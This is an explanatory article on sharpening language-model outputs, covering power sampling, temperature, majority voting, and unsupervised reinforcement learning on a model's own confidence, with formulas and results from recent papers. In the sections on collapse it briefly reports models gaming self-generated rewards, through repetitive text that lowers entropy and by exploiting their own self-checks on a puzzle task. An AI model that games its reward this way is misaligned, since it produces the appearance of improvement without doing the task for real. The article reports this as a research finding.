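At a = 4, the model gains 12 points of accuracy, but its log loss is almost 80% higher. Its confidence in the top answer is now 94%, although that answer is still right on only 60% of the questions. Sharpening further could add less than two points of accuracy.

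If the original model is still available, a developer can get the higher accuracy without the inflated confidence by always outputting the top answer and showing the original model's probability of 0.6 beside it.

Now suppose the first answer is right on only 20% of the questions, the second on 70% and the third on 10%, while the model's probabilities stay the same. Sampling is right 34% of the time. Sharpening with a = 4 lowers this to 23% and raises overconfidence in the first answer from 40 percentage points to 74.

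Sharpening can raise accuracy even when the model's top answer is usually wrong. If the three answers were right on 20%, 10% and 5% of the questions, and all three were wrong on the rest, sharpening would raise accuracy from 15.5% to 19.4%. Sharpening fails in the other case because the model ranks the answers in the wrong order.

### The general condition

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, give the exact condition for a single question. Write A for accuracy, and let r be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. Then

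$$\frac{dA}{da} = \text{Cov}(r, \log p) = A(1-A)\,\big(\mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

where μ is the average of log p over the right or the wrong responses, with each response weighted by its current sharpened probability. A small increase in a moves probability toward responses whose log p is above average and away from the others. Accuracy rises if right responses have higher log-probability, on average, than wrong ones.

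The covariance form also works for a set of questions like the one above, with r as the fraction of the time each answer is right. At a = 1, the covariance is 0.098 in the calibrated example, so accuracy initially rises at 9.8 points per unit of a. In the example with the wrong order, the covariance is −0.032, so accuracy initially falls at 3.2 points per unit.

If a model is calibrated on every candidate answer, concentrating probability on the most likely one can't lower its accuracy, because more probable answers are right more often. Even a badly overconfident or underconfident model benefits if it ranks the candidates well.

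Underconfident models, such as base models reasoning step by step through grade-school mathematics, can gain the most from sharpening. Suppose the top answer has probability 0.4, thirty other answers have 0.02 each, and the top answer is right on 95% of the questions. Sharpening with a = 2 raises the top answer's probability to 0.93 and accuracy from about 38% to about 88%. It also improves calibration, because 0.93 is much closer than 0.4 to the 95% rate at which the top answer is right.

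### Sharpening responses or answers

The condition can hold under mild sharpening and fail under stronger sharpening. Suppose a model writes two correct solutions to a problem with probability 0.30 each, one wrong solution with probability 0.32, and eight other wrong solutions with probability 0.01 each. The nine wrong solutions all end in different answers. Accuracy is 60% without sharpening and rises to 64% at a = 2, because sharpening nearly eliminates the eight unlikely mistakes. It then falls to 42% at a = 16 and 3% at a = 64, as the model comes to give almost only its likeliest response, which is wrong. Xiao and colleagues prove that, in general, accuracy as a grows without limit depends on whether the likeliest right response is more probable than the likeliest wrong one.

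The right answer in this example has a total probability of 0.60, which the model splits between two solutions. Adding their probabilities before sharpening avoids the problem, and at a = 4 the right answer then gets 93%. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) proposes sharpening these answer totals. The limiting case of this method is self-consistency, or majority voting, which samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer.

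Sharpening the distribution over whole responses doesn't necessarily help a later vote among sampled answers. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) reports that sharpening can raise the probability of correct solutions while shrinking the right answer's lead over the most likely wrong answer. For example, the right answer's probability might rise from 0.40 to 0.45 while the wrong answer's rises from 0.15 to 0.40. A vote over a few samples is then more likely to go wrong, even though each sample is more likely to be right.

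Like other forms of sharpening, voting fails when the model's most common answer is wrong, and taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) counts a problem as a backfire if a vote over 64 samples is less accurate than a single sample, and reports that this happened on most hard science problems for small models. It also tested two methods that use a few samples to decide when to vote, and neither prevented the loss of accuracy.

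### Why a low temperature does something different

The example of the three writers showed that lowering the temperature at each token can favour a different answer than sharpening the distribution over whole responses does. A two-step tree shows why.

Suppose a model can solve an equation by factoring or by substitution. It starts with factoring 40% of the time and then always writes the same solution. The other 60% of the time, it starts with substitution and then writes one of three solutions with equal probability.

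| | The factoring solution | Each substitution solution |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temperature 1/4 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Whole responses raised to the power 4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |

At the first step, the low temperature compares only 0.4 with 0.6, so it favours substitution. Sharpening whole responses compares 0.4 with 0.2, so it favours factoring. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, write the difference as a look-ahead factor ζ:

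$$p_a(\text{next token } v) \propto p(v)^a\,\zeta(v), \qquad \zeta(v)=\sum_{\text{completions } c} p(c \mid v)^a$$

Low-temperature sampling weights a token v by p(v)^a and leaves out ζ, the sum of the probabilities of the token's possible completions, each raised to the power a. This factor lowers the token's weight when the model is unsure what comes after it. With a = 4, factoring has a ζ of 1 because it has one completion, with probability 1. Substitution has three completions, each with probability 1/3, so its ζ is 3 × (1/3)⁴, or about 0.037.

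This can help in mathematics, where an early choice of method often decides whether a solution works. But if the three substitution solutions were the same correct argument in different words, the low temperature would do better.

### What a model can gain without new information

A model that sharpens itself receives no outside feedback, so it isn't obvious how its answers could improve. The data-processing inequality is the theorem in information theory that processing a signal can't add information about its source. A model trained only on its own outputs therefore can't acquire a fact it didn't already contain.

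Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the gain is computational. A model can easily calculate the probability of a given response, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every model. Ordinary sampling may rarely produce the most probable response. Sharpening searches for it, and training can store the result so that the search needn't be repeated.

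They call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives the base model's most likely response a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. They analyse two ways to train such a model. One samples N responses to each prompt, keeps the most probable, and fine-tunes the model on these winners. The other uses reinforcement learning, with the response's log-probability as the reward and a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The ideal result of this second method is

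$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{\log p(y)/\beta} = p(y)^{1+1/\beta}$$

which is the power distribution again. A penalty of β = 1/3 gives a = 4.

Both methods depend on how often the original model produces its most likely response. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of that response. If that probability is always 0.01, the coefficient is 100. Fifty samples then have about a 40% chance of including the most likely response, and 300 samples have about a 95% chance. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples at least roughly proportional to this coefficient. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid this dependence, but only if the family of models has a helpful mathematical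 structure.

They also prove that greedy decoding finds the most likely response once its probability exceeds one half. Each token in that response then has a probability above one half given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding always selects it. A developer who plans to use greedy decoding therefore gains no accuracy by training the model to raise that response's probability from 51% to 99%.

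These theorems concern how to reach the most likely response and don't guarantee that it is true. Huang and colleagues tested whether it tends to be correct, using seven models on six sets of questions covering mathematics, logic and science. They sampled 50 responses to each question and kept the most probable. This was more accurate than ordinary sampling at temperature 1 for every combination of model and question set, but more accurate than greedy decoding only for some. Correct responses also tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones in every combination they examined.

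Taking more samples sometimes made the results worse. Llama 3.2 3B was too weak for its probabilities to be a good guide. With GPT-3.5 on grade-school mathematics, the most probable responses were short and skipped the reasoning. Scoring responses by average log-probability per token, or by majority vote, generally brought larger gains.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on their own most probable responses. Relative to greedy decoding with the original model, accuracy rose by 19% for Phi-3.5-mini on competition mathematics, but only by 2% on grade-school mathematics. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers chose combinations of model and task that already looked promising and reported the best point in each training run.

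### Power sampling against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du, in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether sharpening alone could match reinforcement learning. Nobody can sample from the power distribution exactly, because rescaling it requires a sum over every possible response. They used Metropolis–Hastings, a standard method that needs only the ratio between two probabilities:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/4.
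2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The software accepts the new version x′ in place of the old version x with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')^a\; q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^a\; q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

4. After ten attempted rewrites, the model adds another block and the process repeats.

The q terms are the probabilities of proposing each version from the other, and they correct for the model proposing some texts more often than others. With enough rewrites, the procedure would draw from the exact power distribution. Karan and Du used a = 4.

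They compared it with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that samples several solutions to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They used GRPO to train each model on competition mathematics. The tests were MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA (science questions). The table shows the percentage of single responses that were correct.

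| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Temperature 1/4 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Temperature 1/4 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
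| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| Temperature 1/4 | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming, which GRPO hadn't trained on. It used no correct answers at all. The largest win, 60 points on HumanEval with Phi, is less impressive than it looks because GRPO had made that model worse than it was before training. (Phi-3.5-mini-instruct had also been through post-training already, so it isn't a base model.)

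On MATH500, lowering the temperature alone produced between 63% and 77% of power sampling's gain over ordinary sampling. Power sampling, a more elaborate method, added another 3 to 8 points but generated about nine times as many tokens.

Later samplers need less computation or are more effective. Ji and colleagues estimate the look-ahead factor from short trial continuations and report that their method runs more than ten times as fast as the original. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in another paper whose title begins *Reasoning with Sampling*, rewrite from positions where the model's uncertainty suddenly rises. They reason that rewriting from a random position usually changes only the details of a solution, whereas these positions are more often where the model chose its method.

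The best power also varies from problem to problem. Xiao and colleagues tried five values of the power a, from 1 to 16, on 20 MATH500 problems. Average accuracy was 17 points lower with a = 4 throughout than with the best value for each problem, and 13 points lower with a = 2. Their method adjusts a during sampling, raising it when the more probable responses also tend to agree with the others on the final answer. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 81.4% on MATH500, against 74.8% for ordinary power sampling. However, it takes a majority vote over its samples, while the 74.8% is for single responses, so some of the gain may come from the vote.

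### Is the power distribution the right target?

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss doubt that power sampling works for the reason its inventors gave. They show that the samplers don't reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. At high values of a, the Metropolis–Hastings version accepts a rewrite almost only when it is more probable than the old text, so the sampler moves toward a likely response and gets stuck there.

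Sequential Monte Carlo can fail in a similar way. This faster method generates many candidate responses in parallel and periodically replaces the poor ones with copies of the good ones. In one run with 64 candidates, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that only about eight candidates still had meaningful weight. By the end, the remaining candidates came from only six different beginnings.

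A much simpler rule, which keeps the four most probable of 16 partial responses every 64 tokens and copies them, did almost as well. With the base model Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0% on MATH500, against 70.6% for sequential Monte Carlo. Zhou and colleagues offer some evidence that sampling can do better than simple selection. Their sampler beat best-of-N in most settings, even though best-of-N could generate at least as many tokens.

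Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution at a = 4 instead of approximating it with a sampler. This brought the models much closer to the distribution than sampling had. Each cell below gives accuracy on MATH500, then on GPQA.

| Model | Temperature 1/4 | Sequential Monte Carlo | Trained to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.4%, 35.1% | 76.9%, 35.8% | 78.4%, 41.0% |
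| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 41.7%, 29.4% | 46.6%, 28.0% | 43.6%, 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 63.1%, 31.4% | 70.6%, 31.9% | collapsed |

If the power distribution itself caused the gains, matching it more closely should have produced larger gains. That happened with only one of the three models, and Talwar and colleagues describe the gains as noisy.

The base model collapsed into very short responses, a likely result because every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one. If each token has probability 0.9, a response of 100 tokens is about 38,000 times as probable as one of 200. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power increases that ratio to about 2 × 10¹⁸. The approximate samplers avoided this problem because they never got close to the target distribution.

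Another experiment from October 2026 had much better results. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce in one attempt what a sampler finds by comparing 16 candidates. The model being trained writes the candidates, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them. Training then weights each complete response using those scores, without using any correct answers.

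On 250 MATH500 problems, the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.8% with one response and 79.2% with the 16-candidate sampler. The trained model scored 78.4% with one response, an improvement 94% as large as the sampler's. On a set of 200 problems, training added 23.0 points at temperature 1 but only 8.4 at temperature 1/4, because the low temperature had already sharpened the original model's output distribution.

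The method also worked on other models when Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues added a second training term, which keeps next-token probabilities near those of the original model at temperature 1/4. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 3.25 points on MATH500 with this term and lost 4.75 without it. Lowering the temperature had barely helped that model, which suggests it had little left to gain from sharpening.

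The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The successful method doesn't match the power distribution very closely. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues estimated that a smaller model had learned to sharpen by a power of between 1.19 and 2.02, well short of the target of 4. Their weights also correct for the advantage a candidate would gain by finishing early, which guards against the kind of collapse that Talwar and colleagues saw. Both results fit the view that moderate sharpening toward likely responses helps, and that an exact match to the power distribution is unnecessary and sometimes harmful.

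### Does reinforcement learning mainly sharpen?

If sharpening can match reinforcement learning, perhaps reinforcement learning works mostly by sharpening. The weak version of this claim is that reinforcement learning mostly redistributes probability among solutions the base model could already write. The strong version adds that it mainly favours the solutions the base model already rated as likely.

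Unlike sharpening, reinforcement learning with correct answers uses information about which answers are right. With a reward r for correctness and a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model, training ideally gives each solution y a probability proportional to p(y)e^{r(y)/β}. Suppose the right answer to a training question is the one with probability 0.3 in the example at the start of this section. Sharpening with a = 4 reduces its probability to 0.06, while a reward of 1 with β = 0.5 raises it to 0.76. Under either method, a solution with zero probability in the base model stays at zero.

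Results from Yue and colleagues (2025) support the weak version. They found that base models catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem. This suggests that the trained models mostly find solutions the base model could already reach, and that their solutions are somewhat less diverse. Karan and Du's results also favour the strong version. On MATH500, their GRPO-trained model's responses clustered where the base model assigned the highest probabilities.

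The strong version of the claim holds up less well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling brought no consistent gain over ordinary sampling, and it raised the share of responses that never reached a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. On MATH500, power sampling improved the accuracy of three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points, while reinforcement learning added about 13 points for each. Ordinary sampling in this study already used a temperature of 0.6, which partly explains why the gains from power sampling are so much smaller than Karan and Du's.

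To find which changes mattered most, Zhang and colleagues let the base model write each solution but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This affected only about 4% of tokens but raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the full gain. All of these solutions began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to start with that word, with no other substitutions, recovered 35% of the gain.

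In another test they kept the same opening but, at the points of disagreement, used the base model's most likely token instead of sampling. Accuracy reached only 14.7%, so most of the benefit came from choosing different tokens rather than from removing randomness in the base model's choices.

This is good evidence that sharpening each token separately doesn't explain the gain. It's weaker evidence against sharpening whole solutions as the explanation, since the factoring example shows that sharpening them can also change which first token is preferred. Power sampling was meant to test that explanation, but the sampler may have failed to reach its target distribution on such long solutions.

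Whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the base model's reach probably depends on the training method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that under the standard method, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, all 16 attempts in a group will fail 98% of the time. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model past this limit. The comparisons by Zhang, Karan and their colleagues don't rule that out, because they used standard training on models of at most eight billion parameters.

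## Training a model on its own confidence

Reinforcement learning on mathematics normally needs the correct answer to every training problem. In 2025 several groups left out the answers and rewarded models for being confident, or for giving the same answer as most of their other attempts, and accuracy still rose. He, Zuo and colleagues found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) that such gains usually reverse when training continues. They argue that the outcome depends on whether the answers a model already favours are right.

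### Rewards that need no correct answers

For each problem, the model writes a group of responses, often eight, and an algorithm such as GRPO reinforces the higher-scoring ones. These training methods differ mainly in how they score the responses.

| Reward | Score for one response |
|---|---|
| Probability | The product of its token probabilities |
| Average log-probability | The mean of log p over its tokens |
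| Token entropy | Minus the mean entropy of the next-token distributions |
| Self-certainty | The mean distance of those distributions from a uniform one |
| Majority vote | 1 if its final answer is the group's most common one, otherwise 0 |

The first four scores use next-token probabilities, while majority voting uses only final answers. If five of eight responses end in 12, those five score 1 and the other three score 0, even if the correct answer is 15.

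All five rewards sharpen the model. The connection to sharpening is most direct for average log-probability, which equals the reward Huang and colleagues analysed divided by the number of tokens, n. Dividing by n changes the power in their result to 1 + 1/(βn), where β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

### Early gains and the share due to formatting

In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the token-entropy reward to six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. They also tried other rewards on one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows that model's accuracy in percent. AMC is an American school competition that is easier than AIME.

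| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Correct format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| Majority vote | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 55.9 |
| Self-certainty | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
| Token entropy | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

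The entropy reward has the best average, but its whole lead over majority voting comes from AIME, which has only 30 problems.

Part of the gain does not come from better reasoning. These tests can mark a right answer wrong if the model doesn't present it as instructed, for example inside a box. Prabhudesai and colleagues therefore trained each model with a reward for correct formatting alone. This gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about a third of the entropy reward's average gain, and random rewards gave it about the same. On GPQA, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct gained 11.5 points from the formatting reward, compared with 17.5 from the entropy reward. That model had started at 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

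Formatting doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the entropy reward beat the format reward in 25 of 30 combinations of model and test. But on four of the five tests, the models trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers. On GSM8K, the only test with separate training questions, the entropy reward beat the format reward for just three of the six models.

In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten steps on a single problem, lowering its token entropy directly, without reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 53.0% to 78.8% on MATH500, and from 29.2% to 51.1% on average across six tests of mathematics, logic and programming. A version trained by reinforcement learning on 1,200 problems with correct answers averaged 47.2% on the same tests.

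Some of this gain was possible without training. In Karan and Du's tests, a lower temperature alone added 19 points to the same model's MATH500 score. Other models benefited less or not at all. The six-test average rose from 37.3% to 42.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 32.0% to 33.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. It fell from 50.3% to 49.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 49.3% to 44.5% for a model that had been through reinforcement learning.

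With identical settings, different random seeds also produced average mathematics scores that differed by as much as a factor of two, and Gao and colleagues reported peak performance. The method still needed an answer key, because they chose the training problem by how much the model's correctness varied between attempts. Accuracy peaked at around the tenth step and then declined, although entropy kept falling.

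### What one round of majority voting does

He and colleagues explain both the rise and the decline with a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that a response ends in the majority answer, and let q be that probability after training. Suppose the reward stays fixed during the round. The best new model scales up every response with the majority answer by one factor and scales down all the others by another, because any further change would add to the penalty without adding reward. Training therefore maximizes

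$$q-\beta\left[q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right]$$

The first term is the expected reward and the second is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The slope with respect to q is zero when

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1}{\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

One round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If p is 0.6 and β is 1, the odds rise from 1.5 to about 4.08, which raises the probability to 0.80.

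Suppose we repeat the vote, and the next round penalizes movement away from the updated model. For a problem with three candidate answers, the probabilities change as follows.

| Completed rounds | Majority answer | Second answer | Third answer | Chance that 8 samples include the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 94% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 72% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 40% |
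| 3 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 18% |

If the second answer is correct, the model soon stops producing it, and even a reward for correctness would then have no correct answers to reinforce. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named after this kind of failure, in which voting reinforces a wrong consensus.

The repeated growth in the table depends on changing the reference point. If the penalty always used the original model as its reference, the optimum would stay at 0.80 no matter how long training continued.

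### The convergence theorem

He et al. prove that repeating the procedure drives the majority answer's probability to 1. Responses with that answer keep their original proportions relative to one another, and the probability of all other responses goes to 0. If the original majority answer is right on 70% of problems, the model ends up with 70% accuracy and 100% confidence.

The theorem has two assumptions. One is that the majority answer never changes. The other is that training makes progress in every round. The main statement asks only that the majority answer's probability keep rising, which isn't enough, since ever smaller increases could stall at 0.9. The proof uses a stronger condition, under which each round covers at least a fixed fraction η of the distance to its optimum. In the long run, the remaining gap to certainty then shrinks in each round by at least the factor

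$$1-\eta\,(1-e^{-1/\beta})$$

With β = 1, the factor is 0.37 if every round reaches its optimum (η = 1) and 0.94 if every round covers a tenth of the distance to it. The theorem's rate, e^(−1/β), is exact only in the first case.

To check the assumption about a stable majority, He and colleagues trained on four problems separately, taking 1,024 samples at each step. The majority answers never changed, and their shares of the vote rose from between 7% and 15% to about 99% after 50 steps. But their ordinary runs use only eight samples, which makes the vote less reliable. If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the less likely one wins outright in 17% of eight-sample votes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes these chance errors from cases where the model's true majority is wrong. Taking more samples reduces only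 the chance errors.

The theorem covers only majority voting. For most of the other rewards, He and colleagues sketch a proof based on the same feedback loop, in which a more likely response earns a higher reward and so becomes even more likely. Self-certainty doesn't fit that sketch and needs a separate analysis.

### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with rewards based on the correct answers. At first the majority-vote run matched or beat the correct-answer run on three competition tests. The two rewards are identical on every problem where the majority is right, which helps explain this early result. Later the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

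They then varied the temperature, the number of samples, the size of each update batch and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Training eventually failed under nearly all settings. It failed sooner when more samples voted on each problem. With 32 samples per problem the model collapsed within 180 steps, with 16 it collapsed within 220, and with eight or fewer it lasted through one pass over the data. Even a run that combined the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes.

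The default runs had no penalty, and adding one with β = 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. This is weak evidence against penalties in general, because β was so small that, by the formula above, the odds of the majority answer could still grow by a factor of e^200.

Each reward failed differently. The probability reward made responses too short, through the same bias toward short responses that had caused the base model to collapse in Talwar and colleagues' experiment.

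Averaging over tokens removes this problem but lets a model raise its reward by repeating itself. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5, and the model then repeats a phrase for another 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.02. The overall average drops to 0.26, so the reward rises although the reasoning is no better. Models trained on token entropy or average log-probability did fall into repetition. Models trained on majority voting or self-certainty declined more gradually and did not collapse during the first pass over the data.

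He and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, which goes somewhat beyond their results. Self-certainty, for example, stayed stable at every number of samples they tried, though it brought little improvement.

### Training on one problem at a time

To see whether training corrects mistakes or only reinforces existing preferences, He and colleagues trained the same base model separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems. They rewarded average log-probability and checked the greedy answer throughout. In 22 runs, the answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

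The result depended on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct. It was for the two problems that improved, but it alternated between right and wrong for the one that got worse. As with sharpening, training helps only if the model is most confident in the right response to that particular problem.

In another experiment, which seems to contradict this, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of six problems where its most confident response was mostly wrong. Two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. But these were the same two that had improved in the earlier runs, so the model's most confident response to them was already mostly right. Only its greedy answer was wrong, much as greedy decoding missed "Mary Shelley" in the example of the three writers.

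Training on one problem changes weights that the model uses for all problems. Here, training apparently made the model follow its most probable responses on other problems too, which helped on these two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only problems in the training set. The experiment doesn't show that training on wrong answers can fix a problem on which the model's confident response is wrong.

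Larger runs give better evidence that learning transfers between problems. After majority-vote training on a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 68.1% of them right with a single response. A majority vote over 1,024 responses from the original model had scored 50.8%. If training had only taught the model to give its original majority answer to each problem, accuracy couldn't have risen much above 50.8%.

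### Why wrong votes do little harm at first

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at whole batches. Training adds up the weight changes from all the problems in a batch and applies them together. In the paper's measurements on three models, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

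Wrong votes then matter only if their effects point in a common direction. Suppose each problem contributes a useful change of size 1 in a shared direction and an error of size 5 in a different direction for each problem. Over a batch of 256 problems, the useful changes add up to 256, while the errors partly cancel and add up to about 5 × √256 = 80.

In five models from the Qwen and Llama families, majority-vote errors behaved like the unrelated errors in this example. Their effects were about as unaligned across problems as those of random rewards. Apart from sampling noise, the overall update pointed in the same direction as one computed from correct answers. On 76 problems where the majority was wrong, a majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely in 82% of cases, because the update also drew on the other problems in the batch.

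Wilson and colleagues also found that flipping up to 30% of accurate labels at random left the direction of the update intact. But flipping the same share systematically, by targeting the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, ruined it. This may explain why majority voting degrades more slowly than the probability and entropy rewards. A preference for short or repetitive text is the same on every problem, so its effects don't cancel out.

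Training a model on its own confidence matches training on correct answers only near the start of training. The error alignment that Wilson and colleagues tabulate comes from the untrained model and the first 20 steps, and training on correct answers still ended with better results on new problems.

### Removing the wrong votes

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong votes cause the later collapse. They trained three Qwen3 base models and Phi4-mini-instruct with majority votes, then repeated the runs while giving zero weight to every problem whose majority answer was wrong. The ordinary runs improved and then deteriorated sharply, after the accuracy of the votes had already begun to decline. The runs that ignored wrong majority answers remained stable.

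Masking requires the correct answers, so it can identify the cause but can't be used for training when answers are unavailable. Together with the gradient measurements, it suggests that wrong votes do almost no harm at first but cause damage over a long training run. Wilson and colleagues expect their cancellation argument to fail when the same misconception affects many problems, or when a model revisits the same problems until the errors build up.

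Wang and colleagues then tried training with correct answers for only 20% of the problems. A small classifier predicted which votes were reliable and which wrong votes would distort the update most. The researchers kept the votes most likely to be reliable, obtained correct answers for the problems with the most damaging errors, and dropped the remaining problems. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

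| Training signal | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes plus 20% correct answers, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Votes plus 20% correct answers, chosen by classifier | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All correct answers | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Training on majority votes alone achieved 58% to 70% of the gain from full supervision. Adding correct answers for a random fifth of the problems barely helped, because the wrong votes on the other problems remained.

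Other proposed remedies do not use known correct answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) also penalizes responses it identifies as wrong, to limit the damage when votes are widely split, and *Dual Consensus* (2026) replaces the single vote with a two-stage one. Both still depend on the model's own samples, so they are likely to miss mistakes the model makes consistently.

He and colleagues were more hopeful about tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. They trained two Qwen3 base models on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, and rewarded each model according to its own judgment of whether its expression worked. These judgments became less accurate at around step 200, as the models began to exploit their own checking, and then recovered. Accuracy on the puzzle kept improving and ended well above that of the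 same models trained to raise average log-probability.

### Small training sets

Collapse also depends on the number of training problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and for 512 problems each held across three random seeds.

The set of 32 problems is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors build up through repetition, because the model sees each problem 600 times. He et al. suggest that the model overfits to those few problems without changing much elsewhere. By their measure, training on 512 problems moved the model's outputs about twice as far from the original model's as training on 32 did.

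They went further by training on 32 problems for which the original majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right, while agreement among the samples kept rising. Yet accuracy on AIME and AMC improved. The model's general ability survived, but on the training problems nearly all the probability moved to a wrong answer, which is the risk of sharpening.

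This makes small sets suitable for test-time training, in which a model trains on the unlabelled questions it has to answer. Training on the 40 problems of one AMC test improved accuracy on that test and on AIME without a collapse. A user still could not tell from the model's confidence which of the 40 answers are wrong.

### Which models can learn this way

How long a model can train on its own votes depends on its earlier training. In experiments by He and colleagues, the majority-vote rewards for Qwen2.5-1.5B almost never matched rewards based on correct answers by step 200. For a version already trained on another model's reasoning, the match stayed above 80%. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. Larger models weren't safer, and Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B.

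He et al. test base models by measuring how long they take to collapse when trained with majority voting. Across seven models, those that took longer gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. The test needs no answer key and uses less than a fifth as many tokens as full training.

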